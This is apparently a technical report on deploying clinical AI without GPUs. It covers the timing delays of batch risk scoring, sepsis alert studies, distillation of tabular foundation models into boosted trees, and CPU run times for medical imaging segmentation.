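Staff then need time to react. In *Integration of real-time patient vital signs into an electronic transport checklist*, staff moving patients took an average of 17 seconds to notice an abnormal vital sign with an electronic checklist and 35 seconds with a conventional one. They responded within about a minute and a half with either checklist. These staff were standing next to the patient, and a ward nurse with six other patients may take much longer to look at the screen.

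### How old is a batch score?

If a model scores patients in batches every T minutes, a clinician who looks up the latest stored score at a random moment sees one whose age is the batch's run time plus T/2 minutes on average, and plus T minutes at worst.

If a model needs 7 ms per patient, one processor can score a hospital's 800 inpatients in 5.6 seconds. With hourly runs, the scores would be just over 30 minutes old on average. A model ten times slower would take 56 seconds, and the average age would still be under 31 minutes. Running the original model every 15 minutes would reduce the average age to less than 8 minutes and use about 22 seconds of computing an hour. A hospital that needs fresher scores should therefore run the model more often before it buys a GPU. The EHR is more likely to be the obstacle, because it has to supply fresh inputs for all 800 patients at every run.

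By the same arithmetic, if nurses take vital signs every four hours, a sudden change goes unmeasured for two hours on average. The table shows the sum of the average delays on two hypothetical wards, using the Korean charting times and the St. Louis extraction time.

| Stage | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Next measurement | 120 min (every 4 hours) | 15 min (every 30 minutes) |
| Entry in the record | 45 min (by hand) | 4 min (wireless) |
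| Extraction and preparation | 3 min | 3 min |
| Next scoring run | 30 min (hourly) | 7.5 min (every 15 minutes) |
| Scoring 800 patients | 6 s | 6 s |
| Total before the score appears | about 3 h 18 min | about 30 min |

On Ward A, a model that ran instantly would save six seconds out of more than three hours. Wireless monitors would save 40 minutes, and more frequent observations could save over an hour.

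According to *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, batch processing leaves intensive-care staff hours behind the patient's actual condition. That criticism is fair if a hospital extracts its data two or three times a day, but the problem is the long interval rather than batching itself. A batch every 15 minutes adds less delay than hand charting does.

Some risk scores need updating only every few hours. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* describes a model that UCLA ran from May 2021 to December 2023 to predict surgical inpatients' risk of death. Software identified current inpatients every 15 minutes but sent the model its 32 inputs only every six hours. The model ran on specialised servers as soon as the data arrived, and the EHR flagged high-risk patients. Scores were therefore three hours old on average, which is acceptable for planning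 care around an operation but would be poor for spotting a patient in shock.

Deterioration on a ward falls somewhere in between. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, a comparison on 362,926 patient encounters, cites evidence that moving patients to intensive care within four to six hours of the first signs may improve outcomes. Scoring patients in hourly batches uses up an average of half an hour of that time. The comparison is also encouraging for hospitals with weak computers, because NEWS, a simple score that a nurse can work out on paper, identified deteriorating patients better than the AI index built into Epic, a widely used American EHR. At the high-risk threshold, the median warning time was eight hours for NEWS and one hour for Epic's index. eCART, which uses boosted trees, performed best overall, with a median warning time of 11 hours.

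### Timestamps that hide the delay

Developers often miss these delays because they train models on old records, where a late entry can look as if it was made on time. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* gives the example of a nurse who enters a wound-care observation at 10:13 but records its time as 8:20, her estimate of when she saw the patient. Anyone who trains a model on that record may assume the observation was available at 8:20.

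*EHR2Trace* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents software that stores when each event happened separately from when the information became available. In a public sample of 100 American hospital patients, the information for 71% of the timed events became available later than the event itself. The laboratory returned one patient's thyroid result eight hours after the blood was drawn.

They then tested what happens when a developer ignores this. Using 131,007 patients who stayed at least three days, they trained simple models to predict, six hours after admission, who would die by about the time of discharge. One model used every diagnosis from the stay as if doctors had made them all at admission, an easy mistake when a table lists diagnoses by admission without times. Its AUC was 0.965, while a model trained and tested only on data available at six hours scored 0.829. When the researchers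 gave the first model only the data available at six hours, its AUC fell to 0.642, so a hospital that chose between the models by their original test results would have installed the worse one.

The backdated diagnoses caused almost all of the damage. Ordinary lateness had little effect, since a model trained on event times scored within 0.012 of the one trained on availability times. But these models predicted death by the end of a stay of several days. A late blood result would probably do more harm to a model that has to warn of a cardiac arrest in the next hour.

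### Sepsis and deterioration models in live use

Epic's first sepsis model raised many false alarms in American hospitals. In 2022, the company released a second version, which uses boosted trees. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated this version across 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. Each system first tuned the model on its own past data, and the model then scored every patient every 15 minutes.

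The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, higher than the old version's at every site. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, the median warning came 1.9 hours before patients met the criteria for sepsis at one system and 10.3 hours before at another. Warnings were shortest at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, where a quarter of the patients the model caught had 42 minutes' warning or less. Changing from 15-minute to hourly scoring adds 22.5 minutes to the average delay, which would remove more than half of that warning time. At the site with the 10.3-hour median, the added delay would make little difference for most patients.

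Frequent scoring also means frequent alerts. The median patient at the University of Michigan received 93 scores. Across the four systems, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the following 12 hours. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts. When they modelled an eight-hour silence, the number of alerts fell substantially, but the remaining ones were no more accurate.

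The model also depended on a blood count, and a faster computer would not shorten the wait for one. Without it, scores from the first hour after arrival are unreliable, so the researchers discarded them on Epic's advice. Between 10% and 30% of the sepsis cases met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count yet. The reported accuracy therefore leaves out some of the patients who were sickest on arrival.

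The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia ran its model, P-WIN, on live data for 90 days in early 2026 without showing staff the results. P-WIN collected data from the EHR and scored every child in intensive care every 30 minutes (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026, *P-WIN deployment*). It consists of six boosted-tree models with 550 input variables. If a request to the EHR failed, the software used the most recent data it had saved.

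P-WIN flagged 73% of 99 emergencies, such as cardiac arrests and unplanned intubations, between one and 24 hours ahead. It had flagged 80% in the earlier test on old records, but with so few events the drop could be chance. The hospital's existing rule-based tool flagged 39%, and the staff's twice-daily discussion of high-risk children identified 23%, although staff were looking for a wider range of problems. P-WIN's first alert came a median of 15 hours ahead, so the average 15-minute delay added by scheduled scoring matters little for most children. The emergencies it missed happened a median of 25 hours into the stay, compared with 151 hours for those it flagged.

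Tweedy and colleagues also tried a version with only 12 variables, which caught 69%. It had done measurably worse than the full model on old records, but a hospital with unreliable data feeds might still prefer it because it has fewer inputs that could go missing.

Neither study can show whether patients did better. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health that began sending nurses alerts from a sepsis model called COMPOSER. They estimate that the death rate among sepsis patients was 1.9 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. The actual rate fell from 10.3% to 9.5%, and more than half of the estimated benefit comes from a statistical forecast that the rate would have risen to 11.4% without the model. Deaths fell significantly in only one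 of the two departments.

In their data, the time from triage to antibiotics depended heavily on the nurse's response. For an otherwise identical example patient, the expected time was 7.7 hours if the nurse chose to notify a doctor immediately and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. Some of that gap must come from obvious infections getting faster treatment anyway, but it is still far larger than any delay from the scoring schedule.

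According to the review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, Duke University Hospital's Sepsis Watch system updated the risk score from a neural network every hour but checked every five minutes whether patients already met the criteria for sepsis. This schedule suits a hospital with slow hardware because the frequent check is a simple rule. In a six-month pilot, the system was up 99.34% of the time, which means it was down for about 29 hours.

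### What a stale score can do to a patient

The worst result is false reassurance. Suppose a ward's hourly risk list refreshes at 14:00 and shows a woman as low risk, using a blood pressure from 10:00. The time shown on the screen is 14:00, although the reading is four hours old. If her pressure drops at 14:10, the list will still show her as low risk until at least 15:00, and for longer if nobody measures her again. A nurse who uses the list to decide whom to see first may leave her until last.

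Late data can also cause false alarms. *Data Challenges With Real-Time Safety Event Detection And Clinical Decision Support* describes software that compares drug orders with the doses nurses record. When a nurse charts a dose late, the software cannot distinguish it from a missed dose. Making the software wait longer before it alerts leaves real errors unnoticed for longer, but shortening the wait causes more false alarms, which could lead a clinician to give the drug twice.

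The harm from late sepsis alerts can be roughly estimated. In 2017 Christopher Seymour and colleagues studied 49,331 patients in New York hospitals and found that the odds of death were 4% higher for each extra hour before staff completed the first set of treatments. Scoring patients every hour delays an alert by half an hour on average. In a hospital where 10% of sepsis patients die, that delay would mean about two more deaths per 1,000 sepsis patients. This estimate assumes that delay causes the extra deaths and that treatment always waits for the alert. Doctors often recognise sepsis without an alert, so hourly scoring probably leads to fewer extra deaths than this.

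Using saved data, as in Philadelphia, keeps a score on the screen when the EHR connection fails, but the score becomes misleading as the data age. A hospital that does this should show the age of the oldest important input and remove the score once that input is too old.

### How long can each task wait?

The tightest published limit for ordinary decision support comes from HL7's *CDS Hooks*, a standard for alerts that appear inside the EHR at a set moment, such as when a doctor opens a chart or signs an order. The EHR sends a request to the model's service, which returns a "card" for the doctor to read. Under the current version, 2.0.1, the service "SHOULD respond quickly (on the order of 500 ms.)". Here "should" marks a recommendation that a developer may depart from for good reason. An earlier draft had "must". FHIR Chat's *docs / Issue #310 May 2018 Ballot Comment 104* (2018) records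 the University of Utah's objection that speed was desirable but not an absolute requirement, which the working group accepted by 12 votes to none. The standard is still at the trial-use stage.

Half a second is plenty of time to run boosted trees if the data are already available. Fetching the data from the EHR in several separate requests could take that long by itself, so HL7 lets the EHR send the necessary data with its request to the service. A service can also look up a stored batch score, in which case the model's speed doesn't affect the response time. Stored scores don't work for checking a drug dose that the doctor has just typed.

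Live endoscopy needs much faster answers. Video at 25 to 30 frames a second leaves 33 to 40 ms per frame. The polyp detector that Pu Wang and colleagues described in 2018 worked on several frames at once, so it kept up with 25 frames a second even though each result appeared about 77 ms after its frame. A small ultrasound model has run at over 50 frames a second on one CPU core, so a CPU can be fast enough for some video, but a large network needs a GPU.

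The international standard for heart monitors allows about ten seconds between the heart stopping and the bedside alarm. The monitor raises the alarm itself, using simple rules. If a hospital routed that alarm through its EHR, the charting delay alone would make it useless.

A delay of a few minutes matters when a model reads an emergency stroke scan. In a randomised trial published in 2023, Juan Carlos Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues tested software that detects a blocked large artery in the brain and alerts the team by phone. The software cut the time from arrival to the start of clot removal by about 11 minutes. An analysis that took ten minutes longer on a CPU would cancel nearly all of that gain.

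Other scans allow more time. In *Implementation and prospective real-time evaluation of a generalized system for in-clinic deployment* (Hawkins, Olson and colleagues, 2023), radiologists at the University of California, San Francisco, said they wanted an answer within ten minutes of manually sending a brain MRI for analysis. The hospital's own GPU server took 2.9 minutes on average, and under 4.5 minutes for 90% of cases. The scan took about 40 minutes. For hip X-rays, the analysis took 20 seconds, and a staff member then spent a minute checking the image quality.

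How quickly a model must draft text depends on whether someone is waiting for it. The usability researcher Jakob Nielsen put the limit for holding a user's attention at about ten seconds. A large language model on an ordinary computer takes minutes to write a 300-token draft. If the model starts as soon as a scan arrives and the case waits in a queue for an hour, the draft is ready before the radiologist opens the case. Overnight batch runs can produce summaries for the morning round.

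| Task | Longest useful delay | Is a CPU enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Polyp detection on live video | about 0.1 s | Only with a very small network |
| Alert when a doctor signs an order | about 0.5 s | Yes for boosted trees, no for a large language model |
| Heart-monitor alarm | about 10 s | Yes, inside the monitor |
| Draft text while a clinician waits | about 10 s | Not with a large language model |
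| Emergency stroke scan | a few minutes | Only if the analysis takes a minute or two |
| Brain MRI on request | 10 min | Often |
| Ward deterioration score | 15–60 min | Yes |
| Overnight risk list or summary | several hours | Yes |

Slow hardware can meet the limits in the last four rows, but only if requests don't pile up. Lan and colleagues' brain MRI model takes 83 seconds on a CPU. If three scans arrive together and the server handles them one at a time, the third result takes over four minutes. That is fine for a routine MRI. For a suspected stroke, the hospital would need to move the urgent scan to the front of the queue or keep a separate machine for it.

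## How much accuracy is lost when risk prediction must run on a CPU?

Epic's sepsis model and Philadelphia's P-WIN both use gradient-boosted trees, which any CPU can run. A CPU-only hospital therefore loses accuracy only where a model that needs a GPU predicts better than trees. The main candidates are tabular foundation models, which beat boosted trees by roughly 0.01 to 0.02 AUC on small tables with few variables but did worse than trees on two large public intensive-care datasets. Where they do better, distilling them into a model that runs on a CPU can keep some or all of the gain.

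A difference of 0.01 in AUC is small. It means that if 100 patients with the outcome are each paired with a patient without it, the better model ranks one more pair correctly.

### Why trees run fast and tabular foundation models do not

A typical boosted-tree model has 300 trees, each up to six levels deep. To score a patient, the computer compares one value with a threshold at each level of each tree (is the patient over 65?), then adds up the trees' results. That takes at most 1,800 comparisons. Training sets the thresholds, so scoring doesn't require past patients' records.

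Developers pretrain a tabular foundation model, often on artificial tables, to predict the label of a new row from a table of labelled examples. A hospital doesn't train the model further, but must give it the records and outcomes of the hospital's own past patients along with each new patient's record.

*TabPFN-3* (2026), from Prior Labs, the company that develops the TabPFN models, describes a version with 53 million parameters. The network summarises each column of the table, then compresses each patient's row into a fixed set of numbers. Finally, it compares past patients with one another and new patients with past ones. The computation in this last stage grows with the square of the number of past patients. A GPU can do thousands of these calculations at once, but a CPU can do only a few.

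By default, the software repeats this work for every request. It can instead store the intermediate results for past patients and reuse them. On a top data-centre GPU, this reduces the time to between 0.1 and 3 ms per new patient. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports that storing these results in that earlier version takes about 6.1 KB of GPU memory and 48.8 KB of ordinary memory per table cell. A table of 5,000 patients with 40 variables would take 1.2 GB and 9.8 GB respectively. TabPFN-3 needs far less because it stores results per patient instead of per cell. For CPUs, Prior Labs recommends running the full model only on small datasets and using a distilled model otherwise.

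### How distillation works

Suppose a hospital has records of 500 past patients that show who died. Ordinary training labels each patient who died 1 and each who survived 0. A teacher model can supply a more informative label, such as 30% for a patient whose record resembles those of some people who died and more who lived. A student model trained on that label learns to treat the patient as a borderline case, whether or not the patient died.

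But the teacher's input includes the labelled patients. If this patient is among them, the teacher can look up the outcome, and its prediction will be close to 0% or 100%. Such a label adds nothing to the recorded outcome. *Pocket Foundation Models* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five possible classes. A teacher typically spreads its probability over two or three classes for cases that are not in its input, but gives more than 99.9% to the correct class for cases that are.

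The remedy is out-of-fold labelling. The hospital divides its 500 patients into five groups of 100 (the folds), with the same share of deaths in each. The teacher receives four groups with their outcomes and predicts the outcomes of the fifth. After five rounds, every patient has a prediction made without that patient's outcome. The student then trains on all 500 patients. In pilot runs for their health study, Tanna and colleagues found that using three or ten groups changed AUC by less than 0.005.

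The student learns from the teacher's predictions and the recorded outcomes together, by minimising this mixed loss:

L = α · Σ wᵢTᵢ² KL(pᵢ ‖ qᵢ) + (1 − α) · Σ wᵢ CE(yᵢ, qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the teacher's prediction for patient i, qᵢ is the student's, and yᵢ is the recorded outcome. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match. CE, the cross-entropy, penalizes giving a low probability to what happened. Tanna and colleagues set α to 0.7, so agreement with the teacher counts more than agreement with the recorded outcomes.

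The temperature Tᵢ, which ranges from 1 to 5, applies to the first term. It makes the probabilities within both the teacher's and student's predictions more even before they are compared, most strongly where the teacher's prediction is already ambiguous. Multiplying by Tᵢ² compensates for the smaller differences that result. For boosted trees, the first term reduces to a weighted squared difference between the teacher's and student's predictions on a log-odds scale.

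The weight wᵢ could let a small minority of hospital patients dominate the training, because most are at low risk of most outcomes. The weight depends on the entropy of the teacher's prediction, a measure of uncertainty, and peaks at an entropy of 0.7. With only two possible outcomes, entropy in its usual units reaches its maximum of 0.69 at a predicted risk of 50%, so the weight favours the most uncertain predictions, not the moderately uncertain ones that Tanna and colleagues describe. By their formula, a patient at 20% risk counts about 61% as much as one at 50%, and a patient at 5% risk only about 4% as much. Removing the weights changed the AUC of a neural-network student by only 0.001, but the researchers did not report the same test for trees.

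It is also unclear how much the teacher's labels help. On five small datasets, a neural-network student scored 0.829 with the full loss and 0.863 with α set to zero, which leaves the teacher affecting only the weights. The argument for out-of-fold labelling is sound, but neither study includes a student trained without it, so it is unknown how much harm it prevents.

The hospital needs the teacher model only to prepare the labels, but someone has to run it once on patient-level records, somewhere the data may legally be sent. For a few hundred patients, an ordinary CPU may be enough, since nobody is waiting for the result.

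### Results on 19 health datasets

The health study's five authors all work for Lexsi Labs, the company whose software they used for the experiments. They tested six foundation models as teachers on 19 public datasets, covering heart disease, cancer, diabetes, intensive care and other areas. The table gives results for the 16 datasets with two possible outcomes. They measured calibration on 12 of these.

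| Model | AUC | ECE | Time per test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.857 | 0.062 | 0.3 ms |
| XGBoost, default settings | 0.854 | 0.092 | 1.7 ms |
| LightGBM, default settings | 0.853 | 0.090 | 3.6 ms |
| Foundation models (on a GPU) | 0.864–0.875 | 0.053–0.056 | 187–4,010 ms |
| LightGBM students | 0.860–0.865 | 0.058–0.063 | 7–11 ms |
| XGBoost students | 0.868–0.875 | not reported | not reported |
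| CatBoost students | 0.870–0.877 | not reported | not reported |
| Neural-network students | 0.775–0.795 | 0.123–0.125 | 4–5 ms |

The often-quoted times of 7 ms and 187 ms are for scoring a whole test set of 91 to 1,821 patients, not one patient. At the measured rate of 87,000 predictions a second, the distilled model could score 800 inpatients in about 10 ms on a single CPU core, and ordinary XGBoost is faster still. The fastest foundation model would need about a quarter of a second on its GPU. All of these are far faster than any ward score requires, so the reason to distil is the lack of a GPU, not the 26-fold difference in speed.

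### What does "retains 90% of AUC" mean?

Tanna and colleagues report that students retain at least 90% of the teacher's AUC. This percentage overstates how much predictive performance is kept, because guessing already scores 0.5. One neural-network student scored 0.782 against its teacher's 0.870, which is 89.9%, but guessing would retain 57% by the same measure. Measured from 0.5, the student kept only about 76% of the teacher's advantage over guessing (0.282 of 0.370).

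Logistic regression, which multiplies each variable by a fixed weight and adds up the results, had an AUC of 0.857. That is 98.5% of the same teacher's AUC, although the logistic regression was trained without a teacher. A hospital that replaced its logistic regression with the neural-network student would have a considerably worse model.

The tree students did much better. The best LightGBM student with a single teacher scored 0.865, 0.012 above default LightGBM but only 0.008 above logistic regression. XGBoost students reached 0.875, matching the best teacher, compared with 0.854 for XGBoost alone. This is the study's strongest evidence for distillation. CatBoost students scored slightly higher still, but the study has no result for CatBoost without a teacher, so it is unclear how much distillation contributed.

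These results call for caution for several reasons. The default trees are a weak comparison because the researchers did not tune them to each dataset. Three of the 16 datasets are versions of the same breast-cancer data. The researchers also cut the largest datasets to at most 9,105 patients, which removes the large samples that suit ordinary trees best. Finally, they report two different averages for the same LightGBM student, 0.863 and 0.906, apparently on the same 16 datasets.

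Averaging the labels of several teachers added little. For trees, the best combination beat the best single teacher by 0.001 at most, so a hospital can use just one good teacher.

### Calibration and fairness of the students

Temperature scaling removes much of the LightGBM students' calibration advantage over default LightGBM. The method divides every log-odds prediction by a single number chosen on held-out patients. It lowered default LightGBM's expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.069 and changed the students' ECE little. Logistic regression had an ECE of 0.062 without any correction, about the same as the students.

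Neural-network student models had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.12, and their high-risk predictions were consistently too high on the larger datasets. Temperature scaling reduced ECE to about 0.075, but it applies the same correction at every level of risk, so it cannot fix a model whose error varies with the level of risk.

Tanna and colleagues measured fairness on eight datasets by comparing how often a model flags different groups of patients, such as men and women, and how much its error rates differ between them. The difference in error rates matters more in medicine, because a disease can be more common in one group. On average, the LightGBM students had slightly smaller gaps than their teachers, by 0.013 for flagging rates and 0.014 for error rates. One LightGBM student had a wider gap in error rates than its teacher, and the researchers give no margin of error for the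 averages.

With neural-network students, the gap between groups in flagging rates shrank by 0.034, but the gap in error rates grew by 0.041. Such a model could flag men and women at similar rates while missing more of the sick women. The researchers warn against applying their averages to other hospitals and advise checking each student-teacher pair on the groups that matter locally.

### A failure with three classes

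On a kidney-disease dataset with 400 rows and three classes, TabPFN-2.5 had an AUC of 0.985, while the LightGBM model distilled from it had an AUC of 0.749. Tanna and colleagues attribute the gap to their training method, which fits each class separately by regression instead of fitting all the classes jointly. They advise treating distillation with three or more classes as experimental.

This result contradicts their report that LightGBM students of the same teacher kept 100.1% of its AUC on average over the three datasets with more than two classes, which include the kidney dataset. Both can be true only if the students beat their teacher by about 12% on average on the other two datasets. The usual public version of the kidney data has only two classes, with and without the disease, so a few mislabelled rows may have created the third. A hospital that wants to predict several grades of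 a disease should not rely on this method until someone has tested it properly.

### A larger test outside medicine

In *Pocket Foundation Models*, the same group tested the method on 153 datasets, mostly from outside medicine. The best teacher averaged 0.908 and its XGBoost student 0.882. Plain CatBoost, which can be trained on a CPU without a teacher, averaged 0.876. The student therefore kept only about a fifth of the teacher's lead over CatBoost. It beat CatBoost on 51% of the datasets, by an average of 0.021, and lost on the rest by an average of 0.010.

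Tanna and colleagues call this CatBoost model "tuned", but they say they used one fixed configuration for every dataset. Tuning it for each dataset could close the gap with the student. In their own tests for *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, Cannistraci and Vogt (2026) tried 30 settings per dataset. Tuning raised the average AUC of LightGBM from 0.882 to 0.888 and that of XGBoost from 0.880 to 0.888. Those gains are as large as the student's lead over CatBoost, and they require only a CPU and extra computing time.

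The student's average gain over CatBoost was 0.011 on datasets with 21 or fewer variables, but only 0.001 on wider ones. On an advertising dataset with 1,558 variables, the teacher was already slightly worse than CatBoost (0.972 against 0.978), and the student scored 0.950. Hospital models often use many variables. UCLA's surgical model has 32 and P-WIN has 550, so neither hospital should expect much from distillation.

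### Making the foundation model itself smaller

Cannistraci and Vogt, both at ETH Zurich, instead removed layers from the foundation models. These models pass data through a stack of 12 to 24 similar layers, known as blocks. The researchers replaced a run of blocks with a single linear step, which multiplies the numbers entering the run by a matrix and adds a constant. They chose the matrix to match the removed blocks' output as closely as possible. Fitting the matrix requires at most a few hundred rows of data and doesn't require their outcomes.

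Replacing half the blocks lowered AUC by a median of at most 0.002 across eight foundation models, but it did little to speed up prediction on a CPU. On a fast desktop processor, TabPFN-3 ran 1.2 times as fast with half its blocks and 1.4 times as fast with only one of its 24, because the stages before the blocks take most of the processing time. An older version, TabPFNv2, ran 12.4 times as fast with a single block, but its average AUC on clinical datasets fell from 0.904 to 0.862. Removing layers saves memory but does not make a foundation model as fast as boosted trees.

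The study is more useful for its comparison with XGBoost. Cannistraci and Vogt tested both kinds of model on eight clinical datasets, six of which had two outcomes:

| Dataset | Rows | Tuned XGBoost | TabPFN-3 | TabPFN-3 with one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 270 | 0.885 | 0.901 | 0.905 |
| Breast cancer | 699 | 0.988 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 0.828 | 0.842 | 0.840 |
| SUPPORT2 (seriously ill inpatients) | 9,105 | 0.981 | 0.979 | 0.975 |
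| MIMIC-III (intensive care) | 26,538 | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.783 |
| eICU (intensive care) | 30,000 | 0.792 | 0.759 | 0.758 |

TabPFN-3 did better than XGBoost on the three smallest datasets. XGBoost did clearly better on the two large intensive-care datasets, where none of the eight foundation models beat it. TabFM, which has about 1.6 billion parameters, came closest, scoring 0.811 on MIMIC-III.

On the large datasets, TabPFN-3 received at most 3,000 labelled rows, while XGBoost trained on about 18,000 from MIMIC-III and 20,000 from eICU. TabPFN-3 might have been more accurate than XGBoost with all the rows and a large GPU. Prior Labs, which sells the model, reports that on 13 datasets of its choosing, with 100,000 to a million training rows, TabPFN-3 beat boosted trees that had been tuned for eight hours. The unequal comparison is still realistic for a CPU-only hospital, because XGBoost can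 learn from every past patient on an ordinary processor.

Compression can lower AUC only slightly and still make a model miss many more of the patients who die. When Cannistraci and Vogt cut TabFM down to one block, the most extreme compression, its AUC fell by 0.019 on MIMIC-III and 0.014 on eICU. With the alert threshold still set for the full model, the small model flagged a smaller share of the patients who died, down 12 percentage points on MIMIC-III and 17 on eICU. It ranked patients in nearly the same order as before but gave the sickest ones lower probabilities, and many of them fell below the threshold. A hospital that compresses any risk model therefore has to choose the threshold again. Cannistraci and Vogt recommend removing no more than half the blocks for clinical use.

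### TabPFN's own distillation, and its licence

Prior Labs offers a distillation engine that turns TabPFN into a small neural network or a set of trees for one dataset. The company says the result runs on a CPU in under a millisecond per prediction and keeps most of TabPFN's accuracy. In its tests on datasets of up to 10,000 rows, the models distilled from TabPFN-2.5 beat boosted trees tuned for an hour. The engine is closed, so Tanna and colleagues couldn't compare their method with it.

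Anyone may download TabPFN-3 and evaluate it on their own data, but the free licence bars production use of the model, its derivatives and its outputs. This ban seems to cover a student model trained on TabPFN-3's predictions, even though the student contains none of the original parameters. To use such a student on patients, a hospital would probably need a commercial licence, which Prior Labs also sells for on-premises installations. The restriction does not apply to boosted trees trained on recorded outcomes.

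### When does having only a CPU cost something?

Running risk prediction on a CPU loses no measurable accuracy when a hospital has tens of thousands of past patients, or when its model uses dozens of variables. In those cases, tuned boosted trees are as accurate as anything the hospital could run on a modest GPU. Accuracy is most likely to be lost for a rare disease, where a clinic may have 400 past patients and a dozen measurements for each. A foundation model might raise AUC by 0.01 to 0.02 there, and distilling it into XGBoost might preserve most of that gain.

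A larger model doesn't always score higher, even on small tables. *Machine-Learning-Enhanced Non-Invasive Testing for MASLD Fibrosis* (Angelakis, De Vito and colleagues, 2026) describes models that predict advanced liver scarring from age, three blood measurements and FIB-4, a score that doctors calculate from the same four values. The models were trained on 486 Chinese patients and tested on 147 patients from Malaysia and 97 from India. A neural network with only 354 parameters scored 0.77 and 0.67 respectively. TabPFN, with about 7 million parameters, scored 0.69 and 0.66, and FIB-4 alone scored 0.75 and 0.60.

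These figures don't show that TabPFN ranks patients less accurately than the small network. Angelakis and colleagues calculated them at a single cut-off, a predicted risk of 50%, by averaging the shares of patients with and without advanced scarring that each model classified correctly. Only about 28% of the training patients had advanced scarring. The small network's training gave extra weight to this rarer class, which suits it to a 50% cut-off, but the researchers describe no such adjustment for TabPFN. When they compared the models across a range of cut-offs, TabPFN was more useful in Malaysia and the small network in India, though each test group had only about 30 patients with advanced scarring. The study shows that a very small model can be competitive, and that an unsuitable threshold can cancel out the benefit of a better model.

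A hospital can check with fairly little effort whether it is losing accuracy by running on a CPU. It can fit logistic regression and tuned boosted trees on its CPU, then run a foundation model once on the same patients, wherever its data rules allow. If the foundation model isn't more accurate on held-out patients, there is no reason to distil it. In the 153-dataset study, better teacher models consistently produced better students, and a teacher that barely beat CatBoost produced students that were usually less accurate than CatBoost.

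The hospitals with the most to gain are the least able to confirm it, because they have few patients to test on. Cannistraci and Vogt's diabetes test set had about 150 patients, and TabPFN-3's AUC varied by about 0.03 depending on how they split the data, which is twice its lead over XGBoost. A clinic with 400 patients could not reliably tell which model is more accurate.

The difference is also small compared with how much accuracy can change when a model moves between hospitals. For example, the AUC of Epic's sepsis model varied by 0.10 among four American health systems. Apart from the liver study, all of these comparisons drew the training and test patients from the same dataset, so they don't show whether a foundation model would keep its small lead at a different hospital. For most hospitals, the time needed to set up distillation would be better spent tuning ordinary trees and recalibrating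 them on local patients.

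## Which medical-imaging models can run without a GPU?

Risk models barely need a GPU, but imaging models can run more than a hundred times slower without one. StrokeSeg, the software described in *Stroke Lesion Segmentation in Clinical Workflows*, outlines stroke damage on brain MRI. Its network took 0.9 seconds per scan on a laptop with a powerful GPU and 149 seconds on an ordinary laptop.

A hospital without GPUs can use many imaging models. Small networks process a single image, or a small region of a scan, in seconds. Processing a whole 3D scan usually takes minutes.

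### Why 3D scans take so long

Many models shrink a flat image such as an X-ray to about 256 pixels a side, or some 65,000 pixels in total. A CT or MRI scan is a stack of slices made up of 3D points called voxels. Typical CT scans in *FlashSegmentator* (2026) contain about 7 to 33 million voxels. On the largest of these scans, a network that stores 32 values per voxel in its first layer would need over 4 GB of memory for that layer alone.

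Most programs cut the scan into blocks, label one block at a time and join the results. The network makes more mistakes near the edge of a block because its input doesn't include the tissue beyond that edge. To compensate, the program overlaps the blocks and averages the predictions, giving more weight to those near the centre of each block.

This overlap adds a lot of computation. Suppose a scan has 320 voxels along each side (33 million in total) and each block has 128 along each side. If each block starts half a block after the previous one, the program needs four blocks along each side, or 64 in all. Increasing that spacing to 80% of a block reduces the number to three along each side, or 27 in all.

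The half-block step is the default in nnU-Net, the standard program for building medical segmentation networks. *Segment Everything, Materialize Nothing* reports that a model labelling many structures in CT scans took 2.3 to 2.9 times as long on a CPU with this default as with the 80% step. Nearly all of the extra time came from the overlap, and the longer step caused no measurable loss of quality. A hospital can change the step with one setting, but it should check the result on its own scans.

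Halving the resolution to 160 voxels along each side saves even more, because the same program then needs only eight blocks. But if that widens each voxel from 1.5 mm to 3 mm, a 4 mm lesion is barely wider than one voxel.

In *OctreeNCA*, Lemke, Kalkhof and colleagues (2025) measured how run time grows with image size on a Raspberry Pi, a bare computer costing about $50. They compared a U-Net, the type of network behind nnU-Net, with their own much smaller model. Their model repeatedly applies a simple learned rule to each pixel and its neighbours, first on a coarse copy of the image and then on finer ones.

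| Square image, pixels per side | U-Net | OctreeNCA |
|---|---|---|
| 320 | 10.1 s | 2.2 s |
| 480 | 23.2 s | 4.9 s |
| 640 | 42.2 s | 8.8 s |
| 960 | out of memory | 21.5 s |

Doubling an image's width and height gives four times as many pixels, and the model takes about four times as long to process them. Doubling all three dimensions of a 3D scan gives eight times as many voxels.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Dice score, which is 0 if the model's outline and the expert's don't overlap and 1 if they match exactly. On microscope images of prostate tissue, OctreeNCA scored 0.86 and the U-Net 0.83, though several other networks reached 0.88. On prostate MRI, OctreeNCA was less accurate than the larger nnU-Net, scoring 0.83 against 0.88.

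### Making a model fit

The simplest way to save time is to analyse less of the scan. In *Towards contrast-agnostic soft segmentation of the spinal cord*, Bédard, Karthik and colleagues (2023) timed several models on a server CPU. On one common type of MRI, a standard 3D nnU-Net took about 50 minutes, while their own model took about two. Their model was also slightly more accurate across all the MRI types they tested, with a Dice score of 0.96 against 0.95.

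Bédard and colleagues crop each image to a box around its centre, where the spinal cord usually is, which probably saves much of the time. Cropping could fail in a patient with a curved spine. By default, nnU-Net also analyses up to eight mirrored copies of each block and averages the results, but users can switch this off. The two networks have almost the same design, so network size doesn't explain the difference in speed.

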